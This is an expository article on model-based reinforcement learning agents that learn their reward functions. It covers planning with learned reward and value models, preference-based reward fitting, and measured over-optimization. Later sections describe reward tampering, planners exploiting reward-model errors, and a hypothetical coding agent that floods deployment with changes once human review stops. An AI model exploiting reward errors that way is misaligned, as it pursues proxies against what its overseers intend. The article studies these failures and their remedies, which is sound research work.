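# Model-Based Agents That Must Learn Their Reward Function

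## The parts of a model-based agent and what it can know of its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards. The system, called an agent, takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that is higher when things have gone better. Over many trials the agent shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A model-based agent uses a model of its environment to predict where various courses of action would lead, scores the predicted futures, and takes the first step of the course that scores best. Programmers can write down the scoring rule for a board game, but in most other settings the agent has to learn one from experience or from people, so its plans depend on estimates that may be wrong.

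### The decision problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use for their survey of the field, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" signals that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for every state it gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by another factor of $\gamma$:

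$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. With a small $\gamma$ the agent is short-sighted.

A reward function covers a single step. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ covers everything that follows: it is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts by policy $\pi$ from there on. Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation,

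$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v^\pi(s') \,\right],$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy picks and $s'$ the state that follows. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a self-consistency condition: for a given policy, the true value function satisfies it and no other function does.

For example, suppose a robot stands at a junction in a warehouse, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Turning left gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. Turning right gives no reward and leads into a corridor. Walking down the corridor also gives no reward and leads to a door, and going through the door gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The return for turning right is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so turning right is much better than turning left, even though the first two steps give no reward. Working backward from the door with the Bellman equation gives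 the same result. The value is 10 at the door, $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in the corridor, and $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ at the junction if the robot turns right.

The standard MDP has one reward function, but questions of safety require two. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the intended reward $R^*$, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward $R$, which is the number that reaches the agent. Suppose the warehouse owners want intact parcels at the door, but a sensor there counts parcels in any condition. Then $R$ is 10 for a crushed parcel, while $R^*$ is not. Any reward the agent receives is $R$, and it never observes $R^*$.

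### Four components and the score of a plan

A model-based agent of the kind discussed here has four parts. Its world model $\hat P$ predicts which state follows a given state and action. Its reward model $\hat r$ predicts the reward of a single step. Its value function $\hat v$ estimates the discounted sum of rewards from a state onwards. Its planner is a search procedure that uses the other three. The hats mark learned estimates. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) uses this notation and groups the world model and reward model together as the agent's model, $\hat m = (\hat r, \hat P)$.

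Moerland and colleagues say that a model gives an agent reversible access to the environment. An agent acting in the world must continue from wherever its last action left it, but with a model it can return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time. Their survey counts the reward function as part of the model, and usually the easier part to learn, because it adds only a single number to the prediction. That seems fair for predicting $R$ in familiar states, but predicting $R$ well does not ensure that the agent has learned $R^*$. A reward model that predicted the warehouse sensor perfectly would still assign full reward to crushed parcels.

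To compare plans, the planner gives each one a score. It starts from the current state $s_0$, takes a candidate sequence of actions, and lets the world model produce the states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ that would follow. Such an imagined sequence of states and rewards is a rollout, and its length $k$ is the planning depth. The score is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i\, \hat r(s_i, a_i) \;+\; \gamma^k\, \hat v(s_k).$$

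The reward model predicts rewards for the first $k$ steps, and the value function estimates the rewards after that. Using an estimate in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping. At the warehouse junction, a planner with exact estimates gives the right turn 8.1 at every depth: $0.9 \times 9$ when $k$ is 1, $0.81 \times 10$ when $k$ is 2, and the full sum of rewards when $k$ is 3. Depth matters when the estimates contain errors, because $k$ determines how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the value function.

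Working systems use this formula nearly unchanged. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an algorithm for continuous control, such as robot locomotion. Its planner draws many action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each by rollout, shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored well, and repeats this a fixed number of times. It then executes one action and plans again from the new state. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) uses the same form of score for simulated humanoids and a real robot arm, and looks three steps ahead by default. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program that searches a tree instead. Each simulation runs down the tree to a new position, evaluates $\hat v$ there, and passes the discounted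 rewards plus that value back up to every action on the path.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R^*$ | intended reward: what the designers want; the agent never observes it |
| $R$ | reward signal: the number the agent receives in training |
| $\hat r$ | reward model: learned predictor of the reward for a single step or state |
| $\hat v$ | value function: learned estimate of the discounted sum of future rewards under the agent's policy |
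| $\hat m$ | the agent's model: reward model and world model together |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor |
| $k$ | planning depth: imagined steps scored by $\hat r$ before $\hat v$ takes over |

### Four kinds of access to the reward

Whether the agent needs a reward model depends on what it can find out about its reward, which varies greatly from case to case.

**The reward can be a known formula.** In chess it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all given at the end of the game. AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, had a perfect simulator of the rules, and whenever its search reached a finished game, it took the result from the simulator. Such an agent does not need $\hat r$, and since winning is the whole task, $R$ and $R^*$ hardly differ.

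**A program the agent may query.** An agent has query access if it can obtain the reward of any state, including one that occurs only in a rollout. In the running example of Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A planner can give the program that computes this reward an imagined grid and get back the reward for an arrangement that has never existed. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) provides a practical example, an agent that learned how its environment moves but was given the underlying reward function, which it used to score imagined actions. Unlike in chess, such a program may represent $R^*$ poorly, and somebody may later change it.

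Query access also requires the world model to produce states in a form that the reward program can read. TD-MPC2 predicts compressed internal representations and never decodes them into observations, so a program written for joint angles and positions could not take them as input. The agent learns $\hat r$ even though the simulator computes its rewards with explicit code.

An agent playing an Atari game sees the points for the moves it makes but learns nothing directly about the points for moves it passes up. MuZero trains its reward model on these observed scores. In the essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes treats this as the defining case for a possible future general AI, in which the agent can learn about its reward function only by seeing it in operation. A program that computes $R$ may well exist, but the agent cannot run it on hypothetical states of its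 choosing.

The kind of access an agent has to its reward depends on the agent's design as well as the task. In chess, AlphaZero has a known formula for the reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues also applied MuZero to chess, but without the rules, so it learned from the results of the games it played. Its search used $\hat v$ even for positions where the game was already over.

**No observed reward.** Everitt and colleagues point out that, outside games, the world does not come with a well-specified reward function. Nobody has a formula for a well-tidied kitchen, for example. People can compare two attempts and pick the better one, demonstrate the task, or give instructions, and the agent has to infer a reward function from this evidence. One common arrangement fits a reward model to the evidence (the next section explains how) and lets the planner call it on any imagined state. The planner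 has query access only in a narrow sense, because the answers come from $\hat r$ and include any mistakes made in the inference. In another design that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent treats $R^*$ as an unknown quantity and keeps updating its beliefs about it. Such an agent can finish an episode without learning exactly how much reward it earned.

General-purpose model-based agents appear to usually learn their reward function from observed rewards. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for a known or learned reward function in its theory, but learns it by regression in every experiment. MuZero and the TD-MPC line, including the 2026 version by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, also learn the reward function. Agents are given a known formula mainly in games and other formal problems. Query access to the reward function is natural in simulation and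 in robot tasks where engineers can write the reward in terms of quantities the model predicts. Agents use evidence from people when the task has no existing score. This is a judgement from examples, since none of these works includes data on how often each arrangement occurs.

### What a planner loses without query access

An agent that learns without planning needs rewards only for states it has visited, because it updates its estimates only from those. A planner also needs a score for every future it compares, and it will reject nearly all of them. In Go, MuZero runs 800 simulations to choose one move. Each simulation ends in an imagined position, and very few of these positions occur in the actual game. Most of the scores that determine a plan are therefore for states where the agent has observed no reward, so $\hat r$ must estimate them from similar states the agent knows.

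Suppose the warehouse robot has always turned left. It has an accurate world model from a floor plan but has never received a reward at the door, and its reward model, based on other doors, estimates the reward there as 2 instead of 10. At depth three the right turn scores $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$, which is less than the 2 for turning left. The robot therefore turns left again and never observes the reward that would correct its estimate. With query access to the reward function, the planner would get 10 for the imagined door on the first attempt, and the robot would turn right.

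Query access fixes only this kind of mistake. If the world model wrongly predicts a wall at the end of the corridor, no rollout reaches the door, so nothing prompts the agent to query the reward there. The program also returns $R$, not $R^*$, so a plan that crushes the parcel still gets a reward of 10. Everitt and colleagues also recommend query access for a reason related to tampering, which a later section covers.

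Query access can, in principle, make the value function $\hat v$ unnecessary as well. Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode for planners that do not use $\hat v$. They roll out each possible policy to the final step of the episode, add up the rewards, and keep the policy with the highest total. With an accurate world model and unlimited computation, this finds the best plan, because the value of a state is the sum of the rewards that follow it.

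Real planners stop searching far short of the end of a task. If a task gave the same reward at every step forever, the share of the return beyond depth $k$ would be $\gamma^k$. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.997 for Atari. At that discount, a five-step plan would cover about 1.5% of the return and leave 98.5% to the value function. The plan would need about 1,530 steps to reduce that remainder to 1%. In chess, AlphaZero had the rules, a perfect simulator and an exact reward, but it still needed a neural network to evaluate positions because its search could not follow every line to the end of the game.

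Dropping the value function $\hat v$ while keeping a short horizon gives bad plans even when every reward is exact. At depth one or two, the warehouse planner then scores the right turn at 0 and the left turn at 2. Hansen and colleagues explain that, in general, a plan that maximizes reward over a finite window is only locally optimal in time and is unlikely to solve the full problem. Deeper rollouts help only as far as the world model stays accurate. The original TD-MPC, introduced in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), therefore starts training at a depth of one and gradually lengthens its plans, because the model's errors early in training would otherwise dominate them.

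The agent also has no program it can query for values. A reward program needs only the state it is given, but the value of a state depends on everything the agent will do afterwards and on how the world will respond. An agent that can query its reward program must therefore still plan with an estimate of value, $\hat v$. An agent without query access must also estimate reward, $\hat r$, and both estimates draw on the same limited record of rewards.

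## How reward models are trained and how planning exposes their errors

An agent that cannot query the reward function learns its reward model from recorded data, usually either rewards from the environment or human judgements. The data cover only a small part of what a planner can simulate, and the planner searches the rest as well.

### Regression on observed rewards

Regression trains the reward model on one stored step at a time, each consisting of a state, an action and the reward that followed. The training program computes the model's predicted reward and measures the error, often as the squared difference. It then changes the model's parameters slightly to shrink the error. If the warehouse robot's model predicts 2 at the door and the robot receives 10, the squared error is 64, and repeated updates bring the prediction towards 10. The model uses the same parameters for all states,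 so these updates also change the predicted rewards at other doors, which may make those predictions more or less accurate.

MuZero trains its reward model jointly with its other components. A representation function turns the recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function computes a value and a policy from each hidden state. To train all of them, Schrittwieser and colleagues pick a stretch of stored play, encode the observations at its start, and apply the dynamics function five times with the actions that the agent really took. After each imagined step they compare the predictions with their targets, and they add up the errors:

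$$\ell_t = \sum_{i=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+i},\hat r_t^{\,i}) + \ell^v(z_{t+i},\hat v_t^{\,i}) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+i},p_t^{\,i})\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the reward that the environment paid, $z$ is the value target, and $\pi$ is the policy that the tree search recommended at that moment. The index $i$ counts imagined steps up to $K = 5$, and the last term discourages large parameters $\theta$. In board games the value target is the result of the game. In Atari games it combines $n$ observed rewards with the value $\nu$ that the search computed $n$ steps later:

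$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The reward targets come entirely from outside the agent, while the value targets for Atari depend partly on the agent's own search. That search uses $\hat r$ and $\hat v$, so an error in the reward model can pass into the value function.

MuZero's loss trains hidden states only to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so they don't have to resemble the screen. During training, the reward model predicts from hidden states that the dynamics function produced, up to five steps deep, so it is trained on some of the errors that function makes. But this training covers only the actions the agent took, and the search tries others as well.

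The Dreamer agents, another well-known line of model-based systems, learn a fuller model of the world. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the parts that current versions share. An encoder compresses each observation, a sequence network carries memory forward, and a dynamics predictor predicts the next compressed state. From that state, separate predictors compute the reward, whether the episode continues, and the original observation. Predicting the observation forces the state to keep details that have no bearing on reward. The paper's three designs use quite different sequence networks, but all keep the reward predictor.

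Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without ever acting in the game during training. Its training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict video. Then a reward head and a policy head learn from the recordings, where existing event labels supply a reward whenever the player completes one of 20 tasks. From each moment in a recording, the reward head predicts the reward for that moment and the next eight steps:

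$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p_\theta(r_{t+n} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's summary of the situation at time $t$. The head outputs a probability distribution over rewards, and the loss is small when this distribution assigns high probability to the reward that occurred.

Such rewards are rare, so Hafner and colleagues fill half of the training data with sequences that complete a task. They train the dynamics only on the other half, which is drawn uniformly, to avoid "optimistic generations". A world model trained mostly on successes would presumably predict success too often, making plans look better than they are.

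In the third phase the agent practises inside its world model. The reward head scores each imagined step, and a value head learns from these scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target as

$$V_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^\lambda\right].$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the target is one predicted reward plus the value function's estimate of the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the sum of every predicted reward in the rollout plus the value function's estimate of what follows. If the reward model overestimates the reward $i$ steps ahead by $\delta$, the target rises by $(\gamma\lambda)^i\delta$. At Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997 and the textbook's $\lambda$ of 0.95, an overestimate ten steps ahead raises the target by 58% of its size.

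Dreamer 4 trains a policy on imagined rollouts, and the policy then chooses actions directly, without search. This moves the optimization from decision time into training, but the optimization still favours whatever the learned estimates overrate, and the agent receives no new rewards in this phase to correct them. The policy still performed fairly well in the real game. Over 1,000 episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Training on imagined rollouts also improved on imitation alone. Minecraft is a favourable case for $\hat r$, though, because its rewards mark definite events such as obtaining an item.

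### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

For a task like tidying a kitchen there are no such events to count. People can still say which of two attempts they prefer, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns their choices into rewards. It treats the probability that a person prefers attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ as a function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B))/\beta}}$$

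$\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. With $\beta = 1$, an attempt has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. For an agent that acts over many steps, the attempts are usually short clips of behaviour, and a clip's score is the sum of $\hat r$ over its steps.

Training then minimizes $-\ln P$ of the choice the person made. Suppose the model scores clip $A$ one point below clip $B$ and the person picks $A$. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the score of $A$ and lowers that of $B$. If the model had scored $A$ one point above $B$, the loss would have been 0.31 and the update much smaller.

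A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and often less. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model's scores and the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate 300,000 choices between pairs of chatbot answers. In 33.6% of the pairs, the sampled choice was the answer with the lower score.

The formula also leaves one constant undetermined, because adding the same amount to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length. That constant can change which plan is best when plans differ in length. In the warehouse, turning left earned 2 and ended the task, while turning right earned 8.1 after discounting. Subtracting 10 from every step's reward changes the left turn's score to −8 and the right turn's to $-10 - 9 + 0 = -19$, so the planner now turns left. Designers have to set the constant some other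 way.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a research programme on this kind of training. A user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour while the reward model learns from the feedback and the agent learns from the reward model. The programme assumes that a model can learn what the user intends accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, people can train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves. The user judges only results, so the agent has to work out which earlier actions led to them.

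Human feedback brings $\hat r$ closer to the intended reward than a parcel counter at the door would. But people judge only what they are shown, and an agent may learn to influence what they see (covered in a later section). Even with flawless judgements, a planner can go wrong using a reward model that fits its data well.

### Rewards for states that cannot occur

A flawed world model eventually predicts a state that the real environment cannot produce. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in Shooter, a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10, and a hit in the bullseye adds 20. The world model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of pixels around it. When the patch is too small to include the approaching bullet, the model predicts a malformed explosion.

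No record of real play contains that broken image, so regression on observed rewards gives no guidance about its value. Querying the game's own reward function does not help either, because it detects properly shaped explosions and returns no reward for the malformed one, even though the imagined bullet hit its target. Since no real screen looks like this, a reward function could assign the image any number and still be correct about the game. For planning, the useful value is 20, because that is the reward the real game gives at that moment.

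Talvitie turned this intuition into a bound. Imagine running one sequence of actions twice, once in the real environment and once in the world model. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s$ and the model in state $z$, which may differ. Let $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$ be the average error in the values that the agent's model assigns over a horizon of $T$ steps. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{val}} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s,a) - \hat r(z,a)|\,\big].$$

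The sum compares the real reward in the real state with the predicted reward in the imagined state. It has no separate term for errors in the world model, unlike more familiar bounds, which treat every wrongly imagined state as if its reward were wrong by the maximum amount. Talvitie proved that his bound is never looser than the corresponding bound with such a term. If the robot's world model blurs the warehouse door but $\hat r$ still predicts 10 for the blurred door, the blur adds nothing to the sum.

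The proof requires a deterministic environment and rollouts whose actions do not depend on the states reached along the way. Random rollouts meet the second condition, but those of a planner that chooses actions based on predicted states do not. A further result covers a simple planner that averages random rollouts. Its loss relative to any other policy is at most $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the value error, plus a term for the planner's own limits. At Talvitie's discount of 0.9 that factor is 40, so the bound allows bad plans even when value errors are modest.

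The bound suggests training the reward model on imagined screens. Talvitie ran the game and the world model side by side with the same actions, paired each imagined screen with the reward the game gave at the same step, and fitted $\hat r$ to these pairs. He compared the result with a reward model trained on real screens and with the game's true reward rule. He also trained the world model in two ways, on real screens and on its own imagined ones. For each possible action, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps.

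When the pixel patches were large enough for perfect prediction, the differences were small. When Talvitie shrank the patches, the world model trained on real screens failed with every reward model. The world model trained on its own imagined screens failed with the true reward function and did poorly with a reward model trained on real screens. With a reward model trained on imagined screens, it performed about as well as a planner with a perfect world model. Training on imagined screens also gave the best results in a variant with moving bullseyes, which the world model could not track.

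Shooter is tiny, and each training pair needs a real run that starts from the same state as the imagined one and repeats its actions. Still, the experiment shows that planning with the correct reward function can be a mistake when the world model is flawed. MuZero's training is similar in that it also matches observed rewards to states its model produced.

### Selection for overestimates

Errors can mislead a planner even when every imagined state is possible and the errors average out to zero. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and each score equals the plan's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which here is the plan with the largest error, so the chosen plan's score is almost always too high. It is too high by about 2.5 on average with 100 plans, and by about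 3.9 with 10,000.

For large numbers of plans $n$, this excess grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. It does no harm in this example because all the plans are equally good. If the plans' true values instead follow a standard normal distribution, as the errors do, the best score among 100 plans averages 3.5, of which half is true value and half is error. With 10,000 plans, the average true value of the chosen plan rises from 1.8 to 2.7. The error rises equally, so the planner overrates its choice more as the number of plans grows, even though it chooses better plans.

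Real planners differ from this example in two ways. Plans that pass through the same state share the error there, so 10,000 plans contain fewer than 10,000 independent errors, which makes the search less likely to find a large overestimate. Planners such as TD-MPC2 make this more likely, because they draw new candidates close to those that scored well and so move towards overestimates that a random search would find only by chance. Whether more search does harm, however, depends on how the errors are distributed. The errors in the example were equally large everywhere, but a reward model usually errs most where it has the least data.

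### Small average error and large loss

In a variant of the last example, the reward model has one flaw. One plan in every thousand leads to an unusual state that the model scores at 10, although its true value is −5. The planner picks such a plan whenever it comes across one.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a flawed plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
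| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −5.0 |

The flaw barely shows in ordinary testing. It raises the average size of the error over all plans from about 0.80 to 0.81, and a test on 100 random plans would miss it nine times out of ten. A planner that considers 100 plans does slightly better than one that considers 10, but one that considers 10,000 almost always picks a flawed plan.

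A plan's average reward error per step is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error on its training data and $C$ is the largest factor by which the plan visits any state more often than the training data did. This holds because each state contributes at most $C$ times as much error to the plan as to the data. Suppose that in one of every thousand training images, glare makes an empty crate look like a delivered parcel, and the model predicts a reward of 10 where the true reward is 0. These images add only 0.01 to the average error. But a robot that parks in front of the glare visits that state 1,000 times as often as the data did, and its error is 10 at every step. If a plan reaches a state that is missing from the data, $C$ is infinite, so the bound does not limit the plan's error however small $\varepsilon$ is.

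More data of the same kind lowers $\varepsilon$ but not $C$. Aouad and colleagues summarize a matching theoretical result for learning from comparisons, which Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023. An agent can fail when it optimizes the reward function that best fits the comparisons, but a pessimistic version, which lowers its estimates where the data are thin, succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

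*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion. It gives conditions under which an agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably causes a catastrophe once it is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the table, too, the best outcome occurs at a moderate amount of search. A proof cannot establish whether a particular environment meets these conditions.

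### Over-optimization as measured

Researchers have measured the rise and fall mostly in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gave the effect its usual name, over-optimization, which means that beyond some point, further optimization against a reward model harms the true objective. Asking people often enough to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

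They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-$n$ is close to what a simple planner does with $n$ random plans. They measured the amount of optimization by how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Let $d$ be the square root of this divergence. The gold reward then follows a different curve for each method:

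$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model and its data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the noise in the Bradley–Terry formula). For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at $2d^*$, or four times the divergence at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the logarithmic curve to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The effect therefore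 persists without an explicit reward model.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts they had 8,192 answers to choose from. In their theory the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

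where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is now the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. In the experiments, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, although plain $\ln M$ did almost as well at 99.0%.

This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but, apart from constants, multiplies the supportable gain by only 1.4. The theory also implies a limit on useful search. Choosing the best of $N$ candidates uses a divergence of about $\ln N - 1$, and the right divergence is about $\ln M$, so the number of candidates worth considering grows roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, and Aouad and colleagues tested it on chatbot answers judged by a model, so it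 is only a plausible guide for planning agents.

The evidence from planners is less direct. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained MuZero more search than it had used in training. In Go, it played as well as a search with a perfect model, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search used in training. In Atari games, scores levelled off at around 100 simulations but did not collapse. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that a less accurate model may explain the plateau. However, MuZero's reward model had learned from the true game score over billions of frames, which is much better training data than a few thousand human judgements.

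### Plans that nobody has tried

We can examine how much harm an exploited error could do in a case favourable to reward learning. People judge outcomes perfectly, but consulting them at every step is impractical, so the agent relies on $\hat r$. The agent has learned no other goal. Its reward model is accurate on situations like those in its training data but wrong about some that are very different. The agent can find promising courses of action by planning, without having tried them.

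There are so many unfamiliar states that the reward model will probably score some of them higher than anything people want. Similarly, when researchers search for the input that an image classifier rates as most dog-like, they don't get a picture of a dog. An agent that searches as hard for the state with the highest predicted reward may find something equally odd, and most odd states of the world would be bad for people. The usual remedy is for people to correct the reward model after they see the strange behaviour, which is too late if the plan does irreversible damage the first time it runs.

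Each premise could be false. A reward model accurate enough to be useful may also generalize well enough that the states it scores highest are good or close to good. The agent's first mistakes may be small enough to correct with feedback. The argument is weakest for an agent that learns by trial and error, because such an agent develops new behaviour gradually and people can see the intermediate stages.

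In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said that the reward models of the time were imperfect but did little harm, because agents could not plan well enough in new situations to optimize them. In her example, a coding model has learned to value getting its changes deployed, which coincides with writing good changes as long as people review them. If the reviews stop, the best plan under the learned reward is to ship as many changes as possible. A model could find this plan by planning afresh, but not by repeating its old habits.

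Leike and colleagues list the planning horizon and the number of search rollouts among the settings that raise an agent's performance, and they expect higher performance to make surprising behaviour more likely. They add that a more capable agent is better at avoiding unsafe states. This holds only if the reward model marks those states as unsafe, because a more capable agent is also better at reaching states that the model wrongly rates highly.

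### Penalties and fresh feedback

One remedy is to lower scores that rest on little evidence. Designers train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then subtract a penalty from the average score where the models disagree. Suppose five models give an unusual state the scores 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 5.7, so a penalty of twice the standard deviation lowers the score to about −1.3, and the planner avoids the state. But models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If all five mistakenly score the state between 9 and 11, the penalty has little effect. Aouad and colleagues list pessimism and ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimization. One paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

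A related remedy keeps the agent close to behaviour that people have already shown. Dreamer 4's imagination phase penalises the agent for departing from the policy it learned by imitation. This limits the factor $C$ directly, because a policy close to that of the recorded players visits roughly the same states. The Minecraft success rates reflect Dreamer 4's full training method, so they do not show how much this penalty contributed. Every remedy of this kind also rules out good plans that happen to be new.

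Collecting fresh feedback on the agent's own behaviour addresses the problem by adding to the training data. When the planner overrates a state, the agent goes there, and the reward or human judgement it receives lowers the estimate. Underestimates aren't corrected this way because the agent avoids the states it underrates, as the warehouse robot did when it expected a reward of only 2 at the door. The method therefore works best against overestimates, which are the errors that planning exploits, provided that the agent can survive visiting the overrated states and that the situations it meets in training resemble those it will meet later.

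*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which the second condition failed. An agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. In training it started in the corner near the goal, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Feedback on the agent's own behaviour during training contained almost no information about the trap, because the agent hardly ever went near it. The resulting reward model recognized none of the unsafe states, and 75% of the test runs failed. The model had also wrongly extrapolated that continuing past the goal, towards the trap, was good.

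### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Reddy and colleagues proposed asking people about hypothetical behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first explores at random and uses the resulting data to learn a world model and a model of likely starting states. It then generates imagined trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of classifiers learns to predict these labels, and $\hat r$ is the average of three fixed rewards, one for each label, weighted by the predicted probabilities. A planner uses $\hat r$ to act only after several rounds of labelling.

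The choice of trajectories matters most. ReQueST searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the learned models give to the trajectory, $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be (this is not the $\lambda$ of Dreamer's value target), and $J$ measures how informative it is. There are four versions of $J$. One seeks trajectories on which the ensemble disagrees, and another seeks trajectories unlike any that the user has labelled so far. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, so that the user can confirm what counts as unsafe. The fourth looks for the highest predicted reward, just as the planner will later, and so it brings overrated plans to the user before the agent carries them out.

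In the task with the trap, the reward model trained this way detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. ReQueST also did better than training on feedback about the agent's own behaviour in a car-racing game played from images, although the training and test situations there were alike. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to more varied clips, because a driver that follows the current reward model keeps producing similar ones and seldom leaves the road.

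The best setting for realism differed between tasks. In the task with the trap, ReQueST needed $\lambda = 0$, which allowed it to place the agent anywhere on the map, including places the agent could not reach from its training start. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that this setting would work best. In the racing game, the best results came from trajectories that were strictly consistent with the world model. An image that no real road could produce is hard to label, much like the malformed explosion in Shooter.

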